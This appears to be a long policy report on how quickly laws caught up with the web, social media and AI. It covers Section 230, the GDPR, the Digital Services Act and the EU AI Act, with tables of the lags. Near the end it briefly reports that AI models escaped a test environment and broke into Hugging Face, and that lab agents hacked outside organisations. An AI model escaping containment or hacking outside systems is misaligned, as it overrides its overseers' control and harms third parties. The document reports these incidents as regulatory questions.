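The public web has two reasonable starting dates. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented it at the physics laboratory CERN, announced it to the public on 6 August 1991. CERN gave up its rights in the software on 30 April 1993, and browsers that ordinary people could use spread that year. The lags here start in August 1991; starting in April 1993 would shorten each by a year and eight months.

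### The first laws for the web

The earliest legal problem was uncertainty about how existing defamation law applied to online services. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its system, because it had not reviewed the text. On 24 May 1995 a New York state court reached the opposite result for a competitor, Prodigy, after an anonymous user had used a Prodigy message board to accuse the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened posts for offensive language. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating posts.

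On 30 June 1995, five weeks after the Prodigy ruling, Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to reverse it. The House approved their text by 420 to 4 in August, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what other people post, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. The same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in June 1997 but left Section 230 in place.

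A 1997 case shows how broadly Section 230 protects companies. After the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted messages on America Online advertising T-shirts that joked about the attack and listing Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the messages, received death threats. He told the company, but more messages appeared, and he sued. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though America Online knew about the posts. Under the ordinary defamation rules that Dickinson relies on, that knowledge could have made the company liable. Congress had removed this liability for other people's posts before most Americans were online.

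The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 28 October 1998 created a narrower liability shield. A company that hosts users' files does not owe damages for their copyright infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material after the copyright owner complains. Congress had been considering a bill on digital copying since September 1995, but no bill limited liability in this way until July 1997.

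The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, signed a week earlier, did restrict companies by requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, reported that 89% of the 212 children's sites it surveyed collected such information and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. A senator introduced the bill in July, and it became law three months later, in October. The drafting took two years and five months if counted from a narrower bill of May 1996, which would have limited the sale of children's details.

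The EU's e-Commerce Directive followed on 8 June 2000. It protects companies that host illegal material without knowing about it, provided they act once they find out, and it bars governments from making them monitor everything their users post.

All four laws came between four and a half and nine years after Berners-Lee's announcement, which is quick compared with aviation or most of biotechnology. But three of the four mainly protected companies from liability. If those laws count as regulation catching up with the web, then catching up can mean reducing a company's legal duties. Congress wrote in the text of Section 230 that its purpose was to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

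### Keeping the rules up to date

Even a law that arrives early has to be revised. The children's privacy rule is a good test of how quickly that can happen, because Congress let the FTC revise much of it without a new statute. The FTC adopted its first rule in October 1999 and kept it unchanged after a review in 2005. In April 2010 it began another review, earlier than planned, because children were using smartphones and social networks. The revised rule of December 2012 extended coverage to photos, precise location and the identifiers that advertisers use to follow a person from site to site. It took effect in July 2013, five years after Apple opened its App Store.

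The next revision was slower. The FTC asked for comments in July 2019 and received more than 175,000, but did not propose a text until December 2023. It finalized the revision in January 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need separate consent before passing a child's data to third parties for purposes such as advertising.

Each revision therefore took effect a little over 13 years after the FTC had adopted the previous version. Drafting took only about a year each time, and the long waits came before the formal proposal, as in the rules GAO examined. The FTC cannot raise the age limit of 13 because it is in the statute, which only Congress can change.

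In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a directive of October 1995 that the Commission had first proposed in 1990, before the public web existed. The Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012. Members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments, and the regulation was adopted on 27 April 2016. It applied from 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The updating lag was therefore 22 years and seven months, including just over four years between proposal and adoption. Courts adapted the old directive in the meantime. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice relied on it to recognise the right to have search engines remove outdated links.

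The EU never adopted the ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to replace a 2002 directive, last revised in 2009, on confidential communications and cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor. The Commission proposed it on 10 January 2017 and wanted it to apply on the same day as the GDPR. National governments needed four years to agree on their negotiating position, partly because they disagreed about how long telephone and internet companies should keep records for the police. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated.

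The proposal never became law, so its drafting time can only be recorded as "more than eight years". But other legislation solved part of the problem. One reason for the proposal was that the old directive covered telephone companies but not messaging apps such as WhatsApp. In December 2020 a new definition in the EU's telecoms code brought those apps under the old directive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed new rules on cookies as part of a different bill.

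### Where to start the clock for social media

Mark Zuckerberg opened Facebook to Harvard students on 4 February 2004 and to the general public on 26 September 2006. Facebook became the largest social network, though it was not the first, and its launch has an exact date.

Harm is harder to date. One early case with a full court record is that of Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri who killed herself in October 2006 after receiving cruel messages on MySpace, then a bigger network than Facebook. The messages came from the account of an invented boy, which Lori Drew, an adult neighbour, had helped set up. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that covered Drew's conduct. Federal prosecutors charged her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that she had used MySpace's computers without authorisation by breaking its terms of service. A jury convicted her of minor offences, but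 a judge threw out the verdict in 2009.

Missouri extended its harassment law to cover such messages from August 2008, 22 months after Meier's death. So a legislature could respond quickly to harm on social media when the remedy was to punish the sender. Rules for the companies took far longer, even measured from this case. Measuring from mass use would shorten the lag, since Facebook announced its billionth monthly user in October 2012.

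### Germany and the Digital Services Act

In August 2015, as large numbers of refugees were arriving in Germany, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, wrote to Facebook to complain that it left racist posts online. That December, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most complaints within 24 hours. A government-funded test in early 2017 found that Facebook removed 39% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, and Twitter 1%. The cabinet approved a bill on 5 April 2017, and parliament passed it on 30 June, shortly before an election.

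The Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Such posts were already crimes before the Act, but prosecuting users one by one no longer did much to stop them, which is Bennett Moses's third kind of obsolescence. Facebook's first fine under the Act, €2 million in July 2019, was for under-reporting the complaints it had received.

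Germany's recognition time is 13 years and two months if counted from Facebook's launch at Harvard in 2004. That starting point is somewhat unfair to Germany, because Facebook had no German version until March 2008. Counted from Maas's letter, the recognition time is 20 months.

The EU took longer. It announced what became the Digital Services Act (DSA) in July 2019 and consulted the public from June to September 2020, according to HSF Kramer's *EU* (2022). The Commission formally proposed the Act on 15 December 2020. According to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*, governments agreed on a position in November 2021 and reached a deal with Parliament on 23 April 2022, and the Council and Parliament signed the Act on 19 October 2022. The Act took 22 months from proposal to signing, close to the EU average. WITA's *Digital Services Act Roadmap* (2023) puts its length at 93 articles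 and 102 pages.

The Digital Services Act kept the liability shield of the e-Commerce Directive but added duties. Platforms must let users report illegal content, explain why they remove a post, and stop showing children adverts based on their personal data, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act starts applying to all online platforms in the EU* (2024). Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Act began applying to these platforms at the end of August 2023 and to all others on 17 February 2024.

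Enforcement added more than two years to the lag. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists a misleading blue checkmark and an unreliable archive of adverts among the breaches. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) explains another breach, the obstacles X created for researchers who wanted data. Like the German fine, this one punished a lack of transparency, not a failure to remove a particular illegal post. This first fine under the Digital Services Act came 21 years and ten months after Facebook's launch.

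Larger penalties followed in 2026. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million and accepted its plan for improvement in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). AliExpress, another shopping site, received a €550 million fine in July, the largest up to then according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). The Commission has settled some complaints against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by accepting its promises to make illegal content easier to report. But it accused the company of failing to protect users from scam adverts in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026). That finding is provisional, and Meta can still respond.

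### Britain and Australia

The British government received an official review of children's safety online, by the psychologist Tanya Byron, in March 2008. Its main result was a council of companies, charities and officials that worked on voluntary measures. A policy paper proposed a legal duty of care and a regulator on 8 April 2019. The Online Safety Bill reached Parliament on 17 March 2022 and became law on 26 October 2023. Its duties on illegal content applied from March 2025, and its duties to protect children from July 2025. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its first fine under the act, £20,000 against the message board 4chan for not answering its requests for information.

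Drafting took four and a half years if the 2019 paper counts as the first formal proposal, or 19 months if the bill does. The longer figure is more accurate because in those years the government published a draft bill, changed prime minister three times and dropped a plan to regulate content that was legal but harmful to adults.

Australia drafted its minimum-age law much faster. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024 and gave the public about a day to comment, and Parliament passed it on 29 November. Since 10 December 2025, large social media services have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Nearly all of the 21 years and ten months between Facebook's launch and that date was recognition time. That figure overstates how long Australia did nothing, because a 2015 law had already created an online safety regulator that could order platforms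 to remove bullying aimed at a child.

So far the age limit has changed behaviour little. Three months after it took effect, 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds in Australia still used social media, according to a British study described in the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) cites data showing that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point. Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts by early December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), but the children who used them may not have left, since they can open new accounts.

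In June 2026, the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum penalty under its social media ban for children (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the higher penalties and wider powers for the regulator in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By October, the regulator was using new powers to prepare a court case over five services, but it had not yet filed one. Australia's highest court began hearing challenges to the ban in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

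Australia drafted its law quickly, then needed more powers within a year. One case isn't enough to show that the haste caused the problem, because a slower parliament would also have needed a reliable way to check ages.

### The American children's bills

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research, leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, which found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Five months later two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders and bullying. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and it died at the end of that Congress. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

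The House and Senate have moved closer but still disagree. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Neither had become law by the time Congress met again after the November elections. By then, supporters were also hoping to pass online safety measures through the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of that bill included a measure, much narrower than a general duty of care, that would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

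### The lags side by side

The table uses calendar months. A statute counts as adopted when it is signed, and a rule when the agency makes its final decision. A lag ends when the main duties apply to everyone the law covers. For revisions, the lag starts from the date lawmakers adopted the previous version. Figures in brackets count from Meier's death in October 2006.

| Rule | Starting event | Recognition time | Drafting time | Phase-in time | Total | Standing in December 2026 |
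|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 230 | Public web, August 1991 | 3 years 10 months | 8 months | none | 4 years 6 months | In force; Congress narrowed it in 2018 |
| US copyright shield | Public web, August 1991 | 5 years 11 months | 1 year 3 months | none | 7 years 2 months | In force |
| US children's privacy Act | Public web, August 1991 | 6 years 11 months | 3 months | 1 year 6 months | 8 years 8 months | In force |
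| EU e-Commerce Directive | Public web, August 1991 | 7 years 3 months | 1 year 7 months | 1 year 7 months | 10 years 5 months | In force; its liability shield is now in the DSA |
| US children's privacy rule, first major revision | First rule, October 1999 | 11 years 11 months | 1 year 3 months | 7 months | 13 years 9 months | Revised again in 2025 |
| US children's privacy rule, second major revision | First revision, December 2012 | 11 years | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 3 months | 13 years 4 months | In force |
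| EU GDPR | Old directive, October 1995 | 16 years 3 months | 4 years 3 months | 2 years 1 month | 22 years 7 months | In force; Commission proposed changes in 2025 |
| EU ePrivacy Regulation | Last revision, November 2009 | 7 years 2 months | over 8 years, never adopted | none | no end | Withdrawn |
| German Network Enforcement Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 13 years 2 months (10 years 6 months) | 5 months | 4 months | 13 years 11 months | Mostly repealed in 2024 in favour of the DSA |
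| EU Digital Services Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 16 years 10 months (14 years 2 months) | 1 year 10 months | 1 year 4 months | 20 years | In force; first fine December 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 18 years 1 month (15 years 5 months) | 1 year 7 months | 1 year 9 months | 21 years 5 months | In force; first fine October 2025 |
| Australian minimum-age law | Facebook, February 2004 | 20 years 9 months (18 years 1 month) | 1 month | 1 year | 21 years 10 months | In force; under challenge in court |
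| US Kids Online Safety Act | Facebook, February 2004 | 18 years (15 years 4 months) | 4 years 10 months so far | none yet | 22 years 10 months so far | Not adopted |

For social media, recognition took between 13 and 21 years. Where drafting finished, it took less than two years, except in the UK, where it took four and a half years, still less than a third of the UK's recognition time. Faster parliamentary procedure would have made little difference to most of these totals.

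### Why the proposals came so late

"Recognition time" is a slightly misleading name for these years, because officials recognised a problem quite early. In January 2008 MySpace agreed on safety measures with the attorneys general of 49 US states. In February 2009 the European Commission persuaded 17 companies, Facebook among them, to sign voluntary principles for protecting under-18s. If we split the EU's lag at that point, as Liu would, officials took five years to respond at all and almost 12 more to propose the DSA. The British lag splits similarly around the Byron review, into four years and 14. The split is rough, because officials in 2009 were worried about bullying and predators and had hardly thought about problems such as election interference.

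One reason for waiting was doubt about the evidence, and clear measurements do seem to have helped. The American children's privacy Act followed the FTC's survey by four months, and the German bill followed the test of deletion rates within weeks. But these examples are weak evidence, because anyone who looks back from a bill will find some study or scandal shortly before it. Australia's age limit is also hard to explain this way. Australia passed it a year after the US National Academies concluded, in December 2023, that research did not show social media to be changing adolescents' health across the population.

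The platforms also held much of the evidence. Outsiders learned what Facebook's researchers had found about teenage girls only because Haugen copied the documents. Lack of access therefore accounted for part of the recognition time, and a government could have shortened it by requiring disclosure long before it knew what to prohibit. The DSA now gives researchers a right to some of this data, and one of X's three breaches was obstructing their access.

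Lobbying is easiest to see once a bill exists. It probably lengthened work on the GDPR, and Meta opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, although Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. But many of the same companies lobbied in Brussels, where the DSA passed in an ordinary 22 months, so lobbying cannot by itself explain why Congress is still stuck. It is nearly impossible to check whether lobbying kept earlier proposals from being written, because undrafted bills leave few records.

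Free-speech law explains more of the American record. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban, 16 months after Clinton signed it. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law to keep sexual material on commercial websites away from minors, but courts blocked it, and the government ran out of appeals in 2009. The laws that survived dealt with data and copyright. In 2025 Congress passed a law that gives platforms 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images posted without consent, but such images are a small and well-defined category. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes a dispute over the duty of care, which critics say would push platforms to delete lawful speech.

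Europe has such limits too. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a law that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts, or one hour for terrorist content. But that ruling came only six months before the DSA proposal, so it cannot explain the delay over the previous decade. European constitutions evidently left room for binding rules, since Germany had adopted some in 2017. The fine on X brought a different kind of pressure. Chan (2025) noted in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that it risked new tension with Washington over free speech.

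The remaining explanation is deliberate restraint, which fits most of the cases up to about 2016. American officials said openly in the 1990s that private companies should lead the development of the internet. European officials preferred codes of conduct, for children's safety in 2009 and hate speech in 2016, and moved to binding law when they lost confidence in voluntary promises. Germany went through the same sequence in under two years. Restraint overlaps with the other explanations, since a government that is unsure of the evidence, or expects to lose in court, has good reason to try a code first.

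A decision to hold back from regulating can also be hard to reverse. Cox and Wyden wrote Section 230 for services such as Prodigy, which ran message boards, and it now protects companies that use software to choose what billions of people see. Congress has added only one major exception, for sex trafficking, in April 2018, 22 years after it passed the law.

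## The EU AI Act from first proposal to enforcement

Formal proposals for regulating social media came more than a decade after the technology. The EU was much earlier in proposing rules for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the proposal had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and some of the duties it did contain will not apply until August 2028.

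### The first draft

The process began on 19 February 2020, when the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a document in which it sets out a policy and asks for comments before drafting a law. The Commission suggested binding rules mainly for uses that could seriously harm people, such as software that screens job applicants. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding law.

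The proposal followed 14 months later and sorted AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law as it now stands, describes four levels. The top level is banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as programs that mark exams or sort CVs, come next. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and assess the system before selling it. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes no duties on most other AI.

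The 2021 proposal classified high-risk systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the developer had in mind. This suits software built to rank job applicants, but not a model that can also write poems and correct computer code, because the developer can truthfully say that it didn't build the model for hiring. If an employer used such a model to rank applicants, the employer might have had duties under the proposal, but the developer would usually have had none, even though only the developer knew how it had trained the model.

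The Commission could have known about such models. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, which could do many tasks from written instructions, to outside developers in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. National governments noticed the gap. They act through the Council, which prepares a position before negotiating with the Parliament, which prepares its own. A Council draft of November 2021 already mentioned general-purpose AI. In their final position of 6 December 2022, governments wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. They left the details to the Commission, which would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to work them out.

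ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, on 30 November. National ambassadors had settled the Council's text before its release, so legislators were already paying attention to general-purpose models. But ChatGPT turned a fairly technical question, about who is responsible for a component of other companies' products, into one of the main subjects of the negotiations.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

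ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, according to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). Parliament was still working on its position, so it could respond, and on 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28 for a text with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that other companies adapt. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks before release and list their models in an EU database. Those whose models generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

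Negotiators then had to merge the two positions in closed three-way meetings. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American companies. Verfassungsblog also describes industry lobbying to keep these models out of the Act.

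The political agreement of 8 December 2023 was a compromise with two sets of duties. Developers of any general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave through adversarial testing, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

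The negotiators reached this agreement 373 days after ChatGPT's release. The Act took another 237 days to enter into force, on 1 August 2024, because lawyers and translators had to finish the text and both institutions had to vote on it. So nearly two-fifths of the 610 days between ChatGPT's release and the Act's entry into force came after the politicians had settled the main questions.

### The computing threshold

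Negotiators needed a test for systemic risk, and they chose the amount of computation that goes into training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A common rule of thumb links this figure to the size of a model:

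training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, nine days before the Act entered into force. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

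The Commission uses a lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its 2025 guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. GPT-3 would have met this threshold but not the one for systemic risk.

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation, and a model that took a great deal of computation may be unremarkable a year or two later. Legislators therefore let the Commission add models below the threshold, and let developers of models above it argue that theirs pose no systemic risk.

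They also told the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act avoids a full legislative procedure. The Commission consults experts, adopts the new figure and sends it to Parliament and the Council. The figure takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can take effect sooner if both say they won't object.

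The Commission has been slow to use this power. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The official text of July 2026 still has the figure from December 2023.

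The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, so legislative procedure can't explain this delay. It may be hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Raising it would exempt models whose abilities have become ordinary, which is what France and Germany wanted. But it might also exempt a new, efficiently trained model that can do more than anything legislators were worried about in 2023. In Bennett Moses's terms, the same rule can cover too much and too little at once.

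### The code of practice

The Act describes the extra duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines. It does not specify what a good evaluation looks like or how a company should decide that a risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asked independent experts to write a code of practice on these matters. They began in September 2024, consulted close to a thousand participants and published three drafts before the final version. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July, only 23 days before companies had to comply with the duties it explains.

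The code's safety chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, test the model against that standard, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The code is soft law. A company may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act lets signatories rely on the code to show compliance, although signing does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. The code also let the EU put current technical practice into its rules without amending the Act. The experts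 took a little over nine months to write it.

### Late standards and missing authorities

For high-risk systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn a legal requirement such as "accuracy" into something a company can measure. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. One difficulty was that they had to start more than six months before negotiators agreed on the law, so the requirements were still changing. The bodies also work by consensus among experts from many countries and companies, which is usually slow.

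National governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that would supervise most AI systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. That figure comes from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which was written for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

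New AI models had little to do with either delay. Appointing an authority is ordinary administration, and the standards cover matters such as risk management and record-keeping, which a bank's credit-scoring program needed in 2021 as much as it does now.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the Act and some related laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance aids were ready, or on a set latest date for each group of duties if that came first. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation requirement and made the latest dates the fixed start dates.

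The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the delays were made because standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

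The amendment took 231 days from proposal to signing, far less time than the Act itself took. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a first set of amendments on 26 March 2026 and a final vote on 16 June. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The presidents of Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, and that deadline probably explains much of the speed.

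The postponement also reduces the number of systems that the duties will ever cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. If a company sells one unit of a CV-sorting program before December 2027, it can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The extra 16 months give companies more time to release products that qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, more than nine years after the proposal.

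In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes a different criticism, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the EU mostly gained time. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that. The delay is easier to defend if the standards arrive soon, but the amendment doesn't guarantee that they will. Its preamble says only that the Commission "should ensure" that the necessary aids are in place in time.

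### The ban on "nudification"

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no new prohibitions. Around the end of that year, users of X discovered that Grok, the platform's AI assistant, would undress people in photographs on request. They generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, causing an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Parliament and the Council were then considering the Omnibus, and Parliament's amendments of March 2026 included a ban on such tools.

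The final text bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Almost any good image generator could produce such material without safeguards, so a company breaks the law only if it intends its system for this use, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Anyone who uses a system to make such material also breaks the law, but someone who produces it by accident does not. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

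The AI Act's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The lag was 11 months from January 2026, when the outcry over Grok peaked. Recognising the problem took about two months, drafting the ban took four, and phasing it in took five.

The lag could equally be measured from June 2019, when an app called DeepNude did the same to photographs of women, which would make it seven and a half years. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that AI-made nude pictures of them were circulating at school. Three months later negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which dealt with deepfakes by requiring that they be labelled. A directive of May 2024 gave member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime. The harm was therefore well known before Grok. In 2026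 the scandal happened to coincide with a suitable bill whose deadline nobody wanted to miss. Without that bill, the Commission would first have had to prepare a new proposal.

Enforcement may be uneven. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament warned in late November 2026 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported. This matters most for small, stand-alone apps, because the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems inside very large platforms and for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Grok appears to fall into both categories.

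### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could discuss them with developers but not enforce them. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the market. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

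The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

The first big case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, which its text does not clearly answer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic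 over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of coverage, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

The text of the AI Act supports both sides of the dispute over whether it covers models still in development. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) does not apply to research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That exclusion makes sense for most products, because an unfinished product in a laboratory seldom hurts anyone outside it. But the same law requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development". The EU needs no amendment if this duty takes precedence, but if the exclusion does, the Act has a gap where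 some of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred. A final answer may take a while. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years from opening proceedings against X to fining it.

### How long the Act took

The table measures each step in years from the proposal and from ChatGPT's release. The dates from August 2024 onwards follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

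| Step | Date | Years from the proposal | Years from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Paper | 19 February 2020 | 1.2 before | 2.8 before |
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 | 1.6 before |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 1.6 | 6 days |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Signing | 13 June 2024 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
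| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| General-purpose model duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Nudification ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

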